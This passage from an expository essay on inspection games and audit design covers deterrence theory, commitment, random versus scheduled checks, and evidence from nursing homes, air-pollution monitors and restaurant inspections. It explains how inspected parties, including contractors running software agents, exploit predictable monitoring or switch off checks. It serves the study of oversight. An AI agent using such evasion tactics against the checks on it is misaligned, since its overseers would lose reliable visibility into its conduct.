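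Becker knew of the pattern and thought his theory could explain it. He reasoned that if offenders respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity, they must be risk-loving. Very rare checks would then be a poor way to deter the people most likely to offend.

Later reviewers have been less sure of the evidence. *How to Punish a Corporation* describes the research on individual crime as largely inconclusive, with most studies finding that harsher punishment does not deter, but it still concludes that certainty of punishment matters more than severity. Mahasuweerachai and SrungBoonmee (2021) found conflicting results for certainty as well. They note that the effect is hard to measure partly because changes in enforcement are seldom random. A city may hire more police because crime is rising, for instance, which can make policing look ineffective. Much of this research also concerns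 prison, and adding years to a long sentence may affect people differently from raising a fine.

Laboratory experiments avoid these problems by setting the probability and the fine directly. Friesen (2009), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, tested 139 students at the University of Queensland. In each of 30 rounds, a student received a trading profit and either paid to comply with a regulation or risked an inspection and a fine. Friesen varied the inspection probability and the fine while keeping their product constant, and paid each student according to one round drawn at random. The table shows the results for seven combinations in which compliance cost 5 Australian dollars.

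| Average fine | Inspection probability | Fine if inspected | Students who complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 20% | $20 | 33% |
| $4 | 40% | $10 | 49% |
| $4 | 60% | $6.67 | 17% |
| $4 | 80% | $5 | 17% |
| $6 | 30% | $20 | 79% |
| $6 | 60% | $10 | 81% |
| $6 | 80% | $7.50 | 68% |

Comparing g with q × F predicts much of this. With a $20 fine, raising the inspection probability from 20% to 30% raised the average fine above the cost of compliance, and compliance rose from 33% to 79%. The prediction is still far from perfect, since about a fifth of the students broke the rule even when complying was cheaper on average.

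With the expected fine held constant, larger fines generally deterred better than more frequent inspections. Friesen made ten comparisons between neighbouring combinations of inspection probability and fine where violations were profitable on average. As inspections became more likely and fines smaller, compliance fell clearly in six comparisons, barely moved in two and rose in two. Becker's theory predicts roughly this pattern for risk-averse people, and an earlier test using lotteries had classed 83% of the students as risk-averse and only 4% as risk-loving.

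Different attitudes to risk might explain why laboratory experiments and crime statistics disagree. Friesen describes an experiment by Block and Gerety on price-fixing, in which students responded more to larger fines, while prisoners responded more to a higher chance of detection. But Block and Gerety found no difference between the groups when they measured attitudes to risk with hypothetical choices. Contractors may resemble students more than prisoners. Friesen also cites research by Shimshack and Ward on water pollution, which found that past fines deterred industrial plants more than past inspections did.

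None of this shows that a fine of $1,250 deters violations when q is 0.8%. Friesen told the students in her experiment the exact probabilities, and the lowest above zero was 10%. People who have to learn a risk from experience often treat a very rare event as if it could not happen, and in experiments where they learn this way, frequent inspections with small fines have tended to work better. An overseer can probably make up for less frequent detection with larger penalties over a moderate range, but should expect less deterrence than the formula predicts when detection is very rare.

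### Choosing the audit probability

The lowest audit probability that deters a calculating violator is

p = g / (s × F)

where F is the largest penalty that the overseer can credibly impose for that violation. For a gain of $10 and a sensitivity of 0.8, the company's options are:

| Largest credible penalty | Lowest audit probability | Daily cost of audits |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 100% | $400,000 |
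| $100 | 12.5% | $50,000 |
| $500 | 2.5% | $10,000 |
| $1,250 | 1% | $4,000 |
| $12,500 | 0.1% | $400 |

The company should use the sensitivity that remains after violators have tried to hide what they did and a second reviewer has confirmed the violation. It should also calculate p separately for each kind of violation, with smaller penalties for lesser ones. If its largest credible penalty for skipping an identity check is $1,000 and sensitivity after confirmation is 64%, it needs to audit about 1.6% of tasks, which costs $6,250 a day. Doubling the audit rate would still deter contractors who can save $20 by skipping the check or who believe audits are half as frequent as they are.

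The penalty has to be one the company would really impose. If losing its contract would cost a contractor $20,000, and the company would really end the contract, auditing about one task in 1,600 is enough in theory. But if the contractor handles a third of the company's tasks, the company may not be able to dismiss it without closing for a week. If the only realistic penalty is a $500 deduction from the next invoice, the company has to audit one in 40 of that contractor's tasks.

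## What happens when the inspector cannot commit to checking

Under the 1% audit, a fine slightly above $1,250 makes skipping the identity check unprofitable, as long as contractors expect the audits to continue. But if every contractor complies, the company pays $4,000 a day for reviews that find no skipped checks. It could save the money by stopping, and would lose nothing until contractors noticed and began skipping checks again.

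Traditional models of enforcement, including Becker's, typically avoid this problem by assuming perfect commitment, as Che, Kim and Mierendorff note in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2026). The *inspection game* lets the overseer act on the temptation to skip checks. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, define it as a mathematical model in which one party, usually with resources for only partial checks, verifies that another follows agreed rules it may have an interest in breaking. They exclude quality control because defects in parts are not deliberate. Some of the company's violations are not deliberate either. An agent's honest mistakes are equally common whatever the audit rate, while a contractor that cheats on purpose will react to it.

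### Origins in arms control

Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, studied an inspector who can check only some of a series of events, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban. In the resulting game, as described by von Stengel (2014) in *Recursive Inspection Games*, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods. The other side can count the inspections, and the inspector catches a violation only by inspecting in the period when it happens.

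Suppose the inspector can make one visit in three months, and a state that wants to break the treaty once would lose as much if caught as it would gain if it succeeded. The inspector's best plan is to visit in the first month with probability 1/4. If it has not used the visit by then, it should go in the second month with probability 1/3, and otherwise in the third. The visit therefore comes in the last month half the time. The inspector tends to wait because an unused visit still deters, whereas a state that has just seen the only inspection can break the treaty in the remaining months without being caught.

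The mathematician Michael Maschler made two changes to the game in 1966. He treated a caught violation as bad for both sides, because it means the treaty has failed, and he let the inspector announce its inspection probabilities in advance. The survey *Inspection Games* by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) covers the theory in arms control and in the many other fields that use inspections.

### Why both sides randomise

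The simplest version has one task and no advance announcement. The contractor decides whether to skip the identity check, and the company decides whether to audit, without either knowing the other's choice. An audit costs the company c = $4. Suppose catching a violation is worth b = $100 to the company, because it can then stop the fraud and correct the contractor's set-up, and suppose the fine goes to the affected customers. The table gives the average results, with the company's amounts measured against leaving the same task unaudited.

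| | Contractor complies | Contractor violates |
|---|---|---|
| Company audits | Company −$4, contractor $0 | Company +$76, contractor −$990 |
| Company does not audit | Company $0, contractor $0 | Company $0, contractor +$10 |

In every cell, one side would do better by switching. If the contractor always complies, the company should stop auditing. If the company never audits, the contractor should violate, and then the company should audit again. In the only stable outcome, or *Nash equilibrium*, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by switching.

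Cheating and honesty pay the contractor equally well at the audit probability given earlier:

p = g / (s × F)

An audit brings the company f × s × b − c on average, where f is again the share of tasks that are violations. This is zero when

f = c / (s × b)

With the $1,250 fine, the company audits 1% of tasks. With c at $4 and b at $100, contractors violate the rule in 5% of tasks.

Becker's argument also leads to a 1% audit rate, but here 5,000 violations still occur each day. About 50 of them fall in the daily audit of 1,000 tasks, and reviewers recognise 40, which are worth $4,000, exactly what the audits cost. If violations fell to 3%, the average audit would bring in only $2.40 against a cost of $4, so the company would cut back and cheating would become profitable again. This doesn't require any contractor to cheat at random. One contractor in 20 might cheat on every task while the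 others never do, and both groups would earn the same on average.

Doubling the fine to $2,500 halves the audit rate to 0.5% and leaves violations at 5%. The company gains nothing from auditing less, because the $2,000 a day it saves on reviews is offset by 20 fewer catches, worth $2,000. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this the "strategic incentive effect", in which each side's incentives affect only the other side's behaviour.

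To reduce violations, the company has to change its own incentives. Cutting the cost of an audit from $4 to $1 would lower violations to 1.25%. Having two people read each audited task would double the cost to $8 but raise sensitivity only from 80% to 96%. The company would then find audits worthwhile only when violations were more common, so the equilibrium rate would rise to 8.3%.

Who receives the fine also matters. If the company kept the $1,250, b would rise to $1,350 and violations would drop to about 0.4%. A bigger fine would then reduce violations as well as audits. But a company that keeps the fines also has a reason to flag honest contractors.

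### What commitment is worth

Suppose the company can bind itself to auditing 1.1% of tasks, whatever it finds. A violation then gains the contractor $10 but costs it $11 on average, so a calculating contractor complies. The company spends $4,400 a day on audits that find no violations. If each skipped check would have caused $40 of fraud, the company avoids about $200,000 a day in losses.

von Stengel proves the general result for games of this kind, building on Maschler's. The inspector commits to the same probability that it would use in equilibrium, and the other side complies instead of sometimes violating. At exactly 1%, a contractor is indifferent between the two, but the company can settle the matter by auditing a hair more often. Contractors are no worse off than before, because in equilibrium cheating earned them no more than honesty did.

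Only the inspector can announce its strategy, because a contractor obliged to follow the rules can't openly declare that it will break them 5% of the time.

Commitment works less well when the inspector has a fixed number of visible checks. In the three-month example, a state facing a committed inspector obeys the treaty until the visit, then breaks it if any time remains, which happens half the time. Commitment still helps the inspector if a caught violation is half as bad for it as a missed one, reducing its expected loss from 0.8 to 0.5 times the loss from a missed violation. The company can avoid the problem by selecting each task for audit independently, with a 1.1% chance, so that a contractor that has just been audited faces the same risk on its next task as on any other.

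### Making the commitment believable

A company that promises a 1.1% audit rate still has a reason to break the promise, since every audit loses money once contractors comply. Contractors know this, so the company needs a way to make its promise credible.

An inspector can start by publishing the audit rate. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) considers inspections that can produce false alarms and finds that, under reasonable assumptions, announcing the procedure beforehand leads the inspected party to comply. But the inspected party has to be able to check that the inspector is following the procedure. Von Stengel imagines doing this with a "roulette wheel" that decides whether to inspect, with a probability that others can verify.

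The company could build a digital version. Each morning it would draw a secret random number, publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, and use the number to select tasks for review. A week later it would reveal the number, and contractors could work out which tasks the company should have selected. They would also need evidence that somebody had read those tasks, such as a short report on each one, because the company could run the draw faithfully and still skip the reviews.

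A fixed budget also removes the temptation to skip audits. If the company pays an outside firm in advance for a year of audits and cannot get a refund, each further audit costs it nothing. The audit cost c in the formula for f is then zero, and so is the equilibrium share of violations. This fails if the company can renegotiate during the year, or if the firm may use up its hours before the year ends.

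Independent inspectors help if their pay gives them a reason to keep checking when there is nothing to find. A bonus for each violation they catch weakens that reason, because inspectors who depend on bonuses will lose interest in auditing honest contractors. Paying per audit keeps them checking but rewards haste, so the company would have to plant violations to test them.

An overseer's wish to learn can also sustain audits, as Che and colleagues show. In their model, a loophole opens and closes over time, and the overseer can't see directly which state it is in. Catching a violation proves that the loophole is open. A quiet period suggests that it has closed, but only to an overseer who has kept looking. They compare three policies:

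- An overseer that ignores past data bases a constant audit rate on the long-run average risk.
- A short-sighted overseer uses past data but audits only when the immediate benefit covers the cost. It stops as soon as things look safe, and then can't tell when they change. In the long run it does no better than the overseer that ignores the data.
- A far-sighted overseer also values what an audit would teach it. When the risk looks low, it keeps auditing at a reduced rate instead of stopping.

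Potential violators who know that the overseer wants information expect more audits than the immediate benefit would justify, so they violate less. This effect depends on the overseer keeping its record of detections secret. If potential violators can see the record, they adjust to the overseer's suspicions at every moment, and the three policies produce equal losses. A company with no other way to commit to auditing may therefore do better to publish how many audits it carries out but keep its recent detections confidential.

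### How people play the game

The prediction that bigger fines don't reduce violations is surprising and needs testing. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports two experiments with 196 participants in Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Half of them could then steal from one another, and the other half could pay to inspect them. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspection cost 5 points and always revealed a theft if one had occurred, in which case the inspector earned 10.

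The fine was 6 points for 15 rounds and 25 points for another 15. One experiment began with the low fine and the other with the high one, so the order could not explain the result. The equilibrium inspection rate is 5/6, or 83%, under the low fine and 5/25, or 20%, under the high one. The equilibrium theft rate is 5/10, or 50%, under both.

Inspectors checked less when the fine was high, as the theory predicts, but thefts fell too. Rauhut and Junker found that the fine affected theft more strongly than inspection. Inspectors adjusted too little to the fine, checking less than predicted when it was low and more than predicted when it was high. Stealing therefore had a higher expected payoff under the low fine, and participants stole more.

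Rauhut and Junker compared the results with computer simulations and concluded that people made errors both in learning what others do and in choosing their response. In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009), a companion paper on an experiment of the same design, Rauhut also finds that people learn only slowly in inspection situations.

An overseer should be cautious about relying on that slowness. Participants had 15 rounds at each fine and saw only the choices of the people they were matched with. A manager who sees a year of audit reports with almost no findings has much better evidence for cutting the audit budget. Software trained on thousands of rounds may adapt even further, which is a reason to test trained auditors against trained opponents. Over time, the outcome could move closer to the equilibrium, and the extra deterrence from a larger fine could fade.

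Bonuses are another case where people may not behave as theory predicts. Suppose the company pays a contractor $10 whenever an audit finds nothing wrong. This makes auditing honest contractors more expensive, so the company audits only when violations are more common, and the equilibrium violation rate rises from 5% to about 16%. In laboratory games between employers and workers, however, rewards worked better than sanctions when employers could use either without inspecting first. Paying for good behaviour may therefore be worth trying, but a bonus owed after every clean audit gives the company another reason to skip audits.

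### When many violators act together

Setting the audit rate exactly at the threshold is risky when the overseer faces many people at once. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies an overseer that commits to audit rates for different kinds of claim, such as applications for benefits. The paper assumes that when several equilibria are possible, the applicants settle on the one worst for the overseer.

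In their example, half the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. Someone entitled to 1 who claims 2 gains 1 but pays a penalty of 4 if audited, so lying stops being profitable when the agency audits a quarter of the higher claims. At exactly a quarter, applicants entitled to 1 are indifferent between lying and telling the truth. In the worst case they all lie, and the agency's result is worth 0.25 per applicant. Slightly above a quarter, everyone tells the truth and the result is worth almost 1.875. No single rate is best, because the agency can always save a little by moving closer to a quarter without reaching it.

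The margin above the threshold can be tiny in theory, though uncertainty about g and s calls for a larger one.

Das and colleagues also prove that an overseer that can commit is never worse off with a larger penalty or a cheaper audit. Becker's trade-off between probability and penalty therefore holds when the overseer can commit, whereas the company that could not commit gained nothing from doubling the fine. They also find that the overseer gains nothing by adjusting audit rates after seeing the claims instead of fixing the rates in advance, as long as penalties rise no more than proportionally with payments. An overseer that pays for each audit can therefore keep its published policy simple.

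A limited audit budget makes collective cheating harder to rule out. Suppose 1,000 people apply in the example. If everyone is honest, 500 make the higher claim, and slightly more than 125 audits will keep them honest. But if all 1,000 make the higher claim, 125 audits cover only one claim in eight, and everyone entitled to less can expect to gain by lying. To prevent this, the agency needs capacity for more than 250 audits, about twice as many as it will use if everyone is honest.

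The company has the same problem with large refunds. The 25 daily audits that deter $500 thefts are enough only if there are about 200 refunds of that size a day. If contractors' agents began sending 2,000 a day, 25 audits would cover 1.25% of them, and stealing would be profitable again. The company should therefore commit to auditing a fixed percentage of these refunds and keep enough reviewers on call to meet it when refunds surge. Agencies that randomise security patrols apply much the same logic to places instead of claims.

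### When automated detection floods the reviewers

Even a committed overseer may fail to deter a violator that can change its methods. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, model a regulator that commits to a detection technology and a firm that can respond to a sanction by redesigning its violation. The regulator then has to detect the new version from scratch. Because sanctions are limited, there are three possible equilibria: the firm complies from the start, does harm but stops once the regulator recognises the violation, or keeps redesigning the violation.

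Suppose a contractor forges identity-check records. Each version of the forgery costs $200 to produce and earns $50 a day until the company recognises it and fines the contractor $1,000. If recognition takes 30 days, each version earns $1,500 and costs $1,200 including the fine, so the contractor continues indefinitely. If the company improves its software and recognises forgeries in 25 days, each version still makes a $50 profit. The company now catches about 15 versions a year instead of 12, but a forgery is still in use every day.

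The contractor stops redesigning its forgeries only when the company recognises each one in less than 24 days. It keeps using the first version, which cost nothing to redesign, until recognition takes less than 20 days. Jin and colleagues find a similar threshold, below which more monitoring can add to the regulator's workload without reducing total harm. If the firm also uses AI to make redesign cheaper, it takes more monitoring to reach the threshold. If a new forgery cost the contractor $50 instead of $200, the company would have to recognise each one in less than 21 days to stop the redesigns.

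Congestion is worst when there are too few people to review what the software flags. In that case, according to Jin and colleagues, the false-alarm rate matters as much as the intensity of detection. Suppose 50 of the company's daily tasks are violations, and an automated scanner flags 80% of them along with 1% of harmless tasks, for a total of about 1,040 flags. Staff who can review 1,000 flags a day will see about 38 of the violations.

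If the company adjusts the scanner to flag 90% of violations, and this raises the share of harmless tasks it flags to 5%, the scanner will produce about 5,040 flags a day. Staff can review only a fifth of them, chosen at random, and will see about nine violations. Adjusting the scanner in the other direction works much better. If it flags 70% of violations and only 0.5% of harmless tasks, it will produce about 535 flags a day. Staff can review them all and will see 35 violations, nearly as many as with the original scanner, for about half the work.

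## Scheduled checks and surprise checks

Some violations persist over time. Suppose the identity check is a setting in each contractor's software, and a contractor saves $20 for every day it leaves the check switched off. The company's logs don't record the setting, so someone has to inspect it, and an inspection always shows whether the check is on. The company can inspect each contractor once every 30 days on average, and must decide whether to do so on fixed dates or by surprise.

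If an auditor checks a system every 30 days, a violation that starts at a random time goes undetected for 15 days on average and at most 30. In general, with checks spaced T apart, the average detection delay is T/2 and the longest is T.

Alternatively, the company could give each contractor a 1-in-30 chance of a check every day, whatever happened on the days before. Under these *constant-rate* random checks, the average delay is T, twice as long as on a fixed schedule, and the delay has no upper limit. About 14% of violations would last more than 60 days and 5% more than 90. The average delay doubles even though the company makes the same number of checks, because random gaps vary in length and a violation is more likely to start in a long gap than in a short one.

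Fixed dates are therefore better against violations unrelated to the schedule, such as a software update that accidentally switches the setting off. The same arithmetic applies to a device that tests its own memory for faults.

A contractor that knows the dates can do much better than an accident. It can leave the check off for 29 days and switch it on for the 30th, which saves $580 a month. No fine will stop it, because it never has to pay one. In general, a violation of length d, shorter than T, can escape a known schedule entirely. Constant-rate random checks catch it with probability

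1 − e^(−d/T)

which is 62% for a violation of 29 days. Each further day with the check off carries a 1-in-30 chance of discovery, so any fine above $600 makes it unprofitable.

The table compares these two options with a third, in which the company checks on one randomly chosen day in each 30-day period.

| Timing of checks | Average delay | Longest delay | Chance of catching a 15-day violation that starts at random | Same, if the violator uses all it can foresee |
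|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30th day | 15 days | 30 days | 50% | 0% |
| Random day in each 30-day period | 17.5 days | 60 days | 48% | 0% |
| Constant rate | 30 days | No limit | 39% | 39% |

A contractor can learn to exploit the third option, which otherwise looks like a good compromise. If the company checks on day 3, the contractor knows it won't be checked again until the period ends. An arms inspector with a fixed number of visible visits has the same problem.

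The company can avoid this by looking at the setting without the contractor noticing. The contractor then can't tell whether this period's check has already happened, so it can't find a safe fortnight. The company has at least a 44% chance of catching a 15-day violation, whenever it starts. This is better than under constant-rate checks, and the average delay is still only 17.5 days. An overseer that can check unnoticed, as it often can with software, should probably spread its checks fairly evenly and keep the exact times secret.

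All these figures get worse if a check can miss the violation. If each check has an 80% chance of detecting it, independent of the other checks, the average delay rises from 15 to 22.5 days on a fixed schedule and from 30 to 37.5 days with random checks at a constant rate. The delay on a fixed schedule also no longer has an upper limit.

### Random checks for effort, regular ones for information

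Economists have studied which timing of inspections gets people to behave well at the lowest cost. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, model a regulator and a firm whose product is either high or low in quality. Quality changes at random times, and a change is more likely to be for the better when the firm makes more effort. The public can't see the quality, and the firm's profits depend on what the public believes. An inspection costs the regulator money and reveals the true quality to everyone. The regulator commits to a plan of inspections in advance and wants the firm to make full effort at all times.

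Inspections reward a firm's effort only if its effect lasts until the next inspection. Suppose the effect of a day's effort halves every 30 days, and the firm will make the effort only if it expects at least half of the effect to remain at the next inspection. On a fixed schedule, the regulator has to inspect every 30 days, because the effect of effort made just after one inspection must last the full interval until the next. Effort made the day before an inspection then earns almost twice the reward needed to motivate it, which is wasteful.

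When random inspections occur at a constant rate, an inspection is equally likely every day. Some come within a week, when most of the effect is left, and these more than make up for the late ones. An average gap of 43 days is enough in this example, so the regulator needs about 30% fewer inspections than on a fixed schedule.

The regulator may also want the information for its own sake, for instance to find a safety hazard before it causes a disaster. Just after an inspection, it knows the firm's quality and would learn almost nothing from another. Its uncertainty then grows for a while and levels off. Random inspections at a constant rate sometimes come too soon after the last one to be informative. Varas and colleagues therefore find that regular reviews are best when information is the main concern. They give the example of aircraft safety, where American rules require one type of check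 every 400 to 600 flight hours. Restaurant hygiene inspections are typically random, and the main worry there is that owners will clean up only for the visit.

When both aims matter, the best policy mixes scheduled and random inspections. After each inspection, a firm gets a "holiday" of fixed length during which nobody inspects it. When the holiday ends, the regulator either inspects the firm immediately or moves it to a second list, from which it picks firms at random regardless of how long they have been waiting. The policy becomes purely random if there is no holiday, and a fixed schedule if the regulator inspects every firm as soon as its holiday ends.

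Varas and colleagues assume that the regulator imposes no fines, so only reputation motivates the firm. They expect that fines would usually favour regular reviews, because a firm with other reasons to make an effort needs less pressure from surprise. In their model, though, a firm can't raise its quality overnight. They compare this to teaching, where professors give surprise quizzes on material that students can cram and schedule exams on material that takes months to understand. Our contractor's setting is like the material that students can cram, because switching it on takes a few seconds.

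### Breakthroughs and breakdowns

Ball and Knoepfle (2023), in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, use a different criterion for choosing between random and regular inspections. They consider a worker on a long project that ends publicly, in either a breakthrough or a breakdown. Working makes a breakthrough come sooner, and shirking makes a breakdown more likely. Evidence of shirking never disappears, so a later inspection can uncover it, and the employer then ends the project. The best timing depends on whether shirking makes the project longer or shorter.

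Suppose a worker's job is to prevent breakdowns, for example by managing a bank's risks. A diligent worker's project never breaks down, while a shirker's has a 50% chance of surviving each month. If the employer plans to inspect in exactly one month, there is a 50% chance that the shirker's project will last until then. If the employer instead tosses a coin between inspecting almost at once and inspecting in two months, the average wait is still a month, but the chance of inspecting the shirker before a breakdown rises to about 62%. This is because an early inspection almost certainly arrives in time and a late one does so a quarter of the time. Random timing therefore deters shirking more than a fixed date does, at the same cost.

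For work that aims at a breakthrough, such as building a start-up, a fixed inspection date is instead the better choice, because it gives the employer the same threat for less money. Suppose a diligent worker has a 50% chance each month of finishing, while a shirker never finishes. Both the fixed date and the coin toss are certain to catch the shirker, after a month on average. But the employer pays for an inspection only if the project is still running. With a diligent worker, the chance of paying is 50% for an inspection fixed at one month and about 62% under the coin toss.

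Ball and Knoepfle prove that the difference in cost between scheduled and surprise checks can be arbitrarily large in either direction, so an employer that picks the wrong kind could pay many times what it needs to.

Their results change if inspections sometimes miss shirking. A second inspection soon after the first will probably miss whatever the first one missed, so spacing them out is better. For breakthrough work, this strengthens the case for fixed dates. For breakdown prevention, fixed dates become best if inspections are imprecise enough. If they are fairly precise, the best policy is a period without inspections followed by random ones, much like the holiday that Varas and colleagues recommend for a different reason.

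Most of the work of the company's contractors is closer to preventing breakdowns. They process refunds every day, and a large fraud is the event most likely to end a contract. If the company hired a contractor to develop a better fraud detector, it would have more reason to inspect on agreed dates.

### Fixed dates for an overseer who cannot commit

Both models assume that the overseer carries out its plan. Achim and Knoepfle (2024), in *Relational enforcement*, drop that assumption and find that checks on fixed dates are best even when the only aim is to make the other side comply.

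In one model, an agent knows whether it is complying with a rule and reports this to an overseer, who can verify the report only by inspecting. The agent's effort makes compliance likely but can't guarantee it, and a lapse lasts for a while. The best policy for the overseer is to inspect at regular intervals as long as the agent reports that it is complying, and to impose the largest possible fine if an inspection exposes a lie. An agent that admits to a lapse pays a running fine until it recovers, but is not inspected in the meantime. It also pays a one-off fine for each new lapse, which is smaller if it admits the lapse early. Without this reduction, the agent would be tempted to hide the lapse and hope to recover before the next inspection.

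The agent therefore tells the truth, and the overseer knows the result of every inspection in advance. The overseer inspects anyway, because the agent would notice a missed inspection, conclude that the overseer had stopped watching, and stop making an effort. The agent can check on the overseer this way because the inspection dates are predictable. If inspections were random, the overseer could skip some and the agent couldn't easily tell.

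The agent's reports are useful only if the overseer keeps inspecting. Achim and Knoepfle open with the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. By 2018, Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work, and congressional investigators blamed the crashes largely on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", the American aviation regulator.

Inspections on fixed dates also cost more than random ones would if the overseer could commit to inspecting at random. To make that commitment possible, Achim and Knoepfle suggest having one body plan the inspections and another carry them out, or sampling in a way that outsiders can verify from public records. The company can make its sampling verifiable by publishing a fingerprint of its secret random number and revealing the number later.

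As compliance lapses and recovers more often, the cost of enforcing the rule with random inspections falls, while the cost of enforcing it with fixed inspections grows without limit. Fixed inspections become more expensive because each one shows less about the weeks before it.

The three papers also differ in what an inspection can reveal. In Varas and colleagues' model, an inspection shows the firm's current quality, so effort today is equally worthwhile whatever the firm did last week. In Ball and Knoepfle's model, it reveals past shirking, so a worker who has already shirked has less reason to stop. Ball and Knoepfle find that periodic inspections are generally best when there are no breakthroughs or breakdowns. The advantage of random inspections in earlier work therefore depends partly on inspectors being unable to detect past shirking.

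Surprise checks are favoured here because looking at the contractor's setting shows only its current state, the contractor can change it at once, and the company has a way to commit. But the company could alter its software to log every change to the setting. A review on a known date could then cover the whole month, and switching the check back on the night before would not hide that it had been off. Contractors would gain much less from knowing the date, and the company would keep the shorter delays of a fixed schedule.

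### Nursing homes between inspections

Many unannounced inspections are still fairly easy to predict. Every American nursing home that takes public money must be inspected at least every 15 months, and about once a year on average. Inspectors arrive without notice and stay for about five days. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) reports that 74% of these inspections come between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. A manager whose nursing home was inspected in January can be fairly sure that there won't be another inspection in May.

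Researchers can usually observe a firm's compliance only during inspections. Nursing homes are an exception because they submit daily payroll records and regular assessments of every patient. Gandhi and colleagues built an index of nursing homes' effort for 2017 to 2019 from staffing levels and two measures of care, including how often patients received antipsychotic drugs. They then compared each home's scores at different points between inspections.

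Effort jumped during the inspection week, as homes called in extra staff. It stayed somewhat high for about 20 weeks, while inspectors might return to check whether the home had corrected its faults. It then fell to a low, flat level until around week 35, when the risk of the next inspection began to climb and effort rose with it. In states with shorter gaps between inspections, effort picked up sooner, which suggests homes were responding to the inspection cycle. For-profit homes responded more strongly than non-profit ones.

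Patients' survival followed the same pattern. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in effort goes with 5.4% lower mortality. Survival rates predicted from patients' medical records at admission hardly changed over the cycle, which suggests that homes didn't produce the pattern by admitting healthier patients at certain times. The pattern also held when the researchers followed patients for up to a year, so extra effort did more than delay deaths by a few weeks.

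Effort rose steeply with the first few percentage points of weekly inspection risk and more slowly after that. Much of the risk in the busy weeks is therefore wasted, and the same total would do more good if regulators spread it over the year. Gandhi and colleagues built a model of the homes' behaviour to estimate how much more:

| Change to inspections | Effect on lives saved | Effect on regulators' information |
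|---|---|---|
| Make timing unpredictable, same number of inspections | 10% more | 2.7% less |
| Make timing perfectly regular, same number of inspections | 12.9% fewer | Less than 1% more |

*Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* estimates that the present inspections save 886 lives a year and that unpredictable timing would save almost 90 more. To save as many lives with the present timing, regulators would need about 10% more inspections (12% in the paper's 2025 version), and some state agencies already struggle to carry out the required number. These figures come from simulations because no regulator has yet tried fully unpredictable timing on these homes, and managers might respond to it in ways the model leaves out.

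The table also quantifies the trade-off in Varas and colleagues' theory. Regular timing gives regulators only slightly better information, and in this case it would leave patients much worse off.

Inspection results can still be useful when nursing homes prepare for them. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, conclude that inspection ratings probably don't reflect homes' true level of quality, because homes respond strategically, but do predict which homes are better than others. The company could likewise use scheduled checks to compare contractors, as long as the contractors all prepare to a similar extent. It shouldn't use them to estimate how often the identity check is off.

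### Air pollution on unmonitored days

Nursing home managers don't know when inspectors will come, but American cities can look up the dates on which the government measures their air. Many of the monitors used to enforce the limits on *particulate matter*, tiny particles that people breathe in, run only one day in six, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes each year's calendar in advance.

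In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around monitors that ran one day in six. The satellite detected 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days, a gap about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, since probably nothing else in a city runs on a six-day cycle. Zou found no such gap around monitors that ran every day, and the gap disappeared at sites where the one-in-six monitor had been retired.

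The 1.6% gap varied widely. It exceeded 7% in counties whose recent readings had come close to the legal limit, but was almost zero when the same counties had recently had clean air. With a 7% gap, an average based on monitored days would understate the true average by about 6%, just when a small error could decide whether a county passes.

Polluters seem to have cut back on monitored days, without making up for it on the others. This takes some coordination, because the EPA judges whole counties and one factory can't do much alone. Local governments have a motive to help, since a county that fails faces tighter rules on its factories and can lose federal money for roads. They can issue air quality warnings that ask people to drive less or otherwise reduce pollution. Across 346 cities and metropolitan areas, Zou found that such warnings were 10% more likely on monitored days.

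The EPA uses intermittent monitoring to save money. In its 1993 figures, a site cost about $21,000 a year on the one-in-six schedule and $41,000 with daily monitoring, so six times as many measurements cost only about twice as much. Choosing the days at random would have required the same number of measurements, but according to Zou the agency chose a fixed cycle to avoid the administrative cost of random scheduling.

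Keeping the dates secret wouldn't help much if the people being checked also operate the monitor. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 monitors for signs that their operators had switched them off strategically, and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. A contractor that runs the company's checking software on its own computers has the same opportunity to switch it off.

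### A few hours' warning

Even very short notice can affect inspection results. Health inspectors in Los Angeles County visit restaurants and food shops unannounced, but many of these share a building, such as a hotel or a food court. If an inspector visits several on the same day, all but the first may expect the inspection. Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, compared 1,913 establishments' results on such days with their results on days when the inspector visited no others in the building.

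Inspectors found 7.75% more violations, and 16.3% more of the most serious kind, when they visited a single establishment than when they visited more than one on the same day. The true effect of a warning is probably larger, because the first establishment visited on those days gets no warning and the data don't identify it. The difference may be greater for the most serious violations because they are the easiest to fix quickly.

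Checking all of a contractor's agents one after another saves the company time, just as a health inspector saves time by visiting a whole food court in one trip. But if the agents share information, the first check will warn the rest. Unlike the inspector, the company can avoid this by checking every agent's setting at the same moment.

### Police checkpoints that move

No experimenter set the conditions compared in these studies. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial in the Indian state of Rajasthan that assigned predictable and unpredictable checks at random, though the difference was in where the checks took place. During a two-month police campaign against drink-driving, some police stations set up every checkpoint at the single best location, while others rotated among three. The researchers also varied the number of checkpoints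 at random. The sample covered 183 police stations in 11 districts, according to *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that organises such trials.

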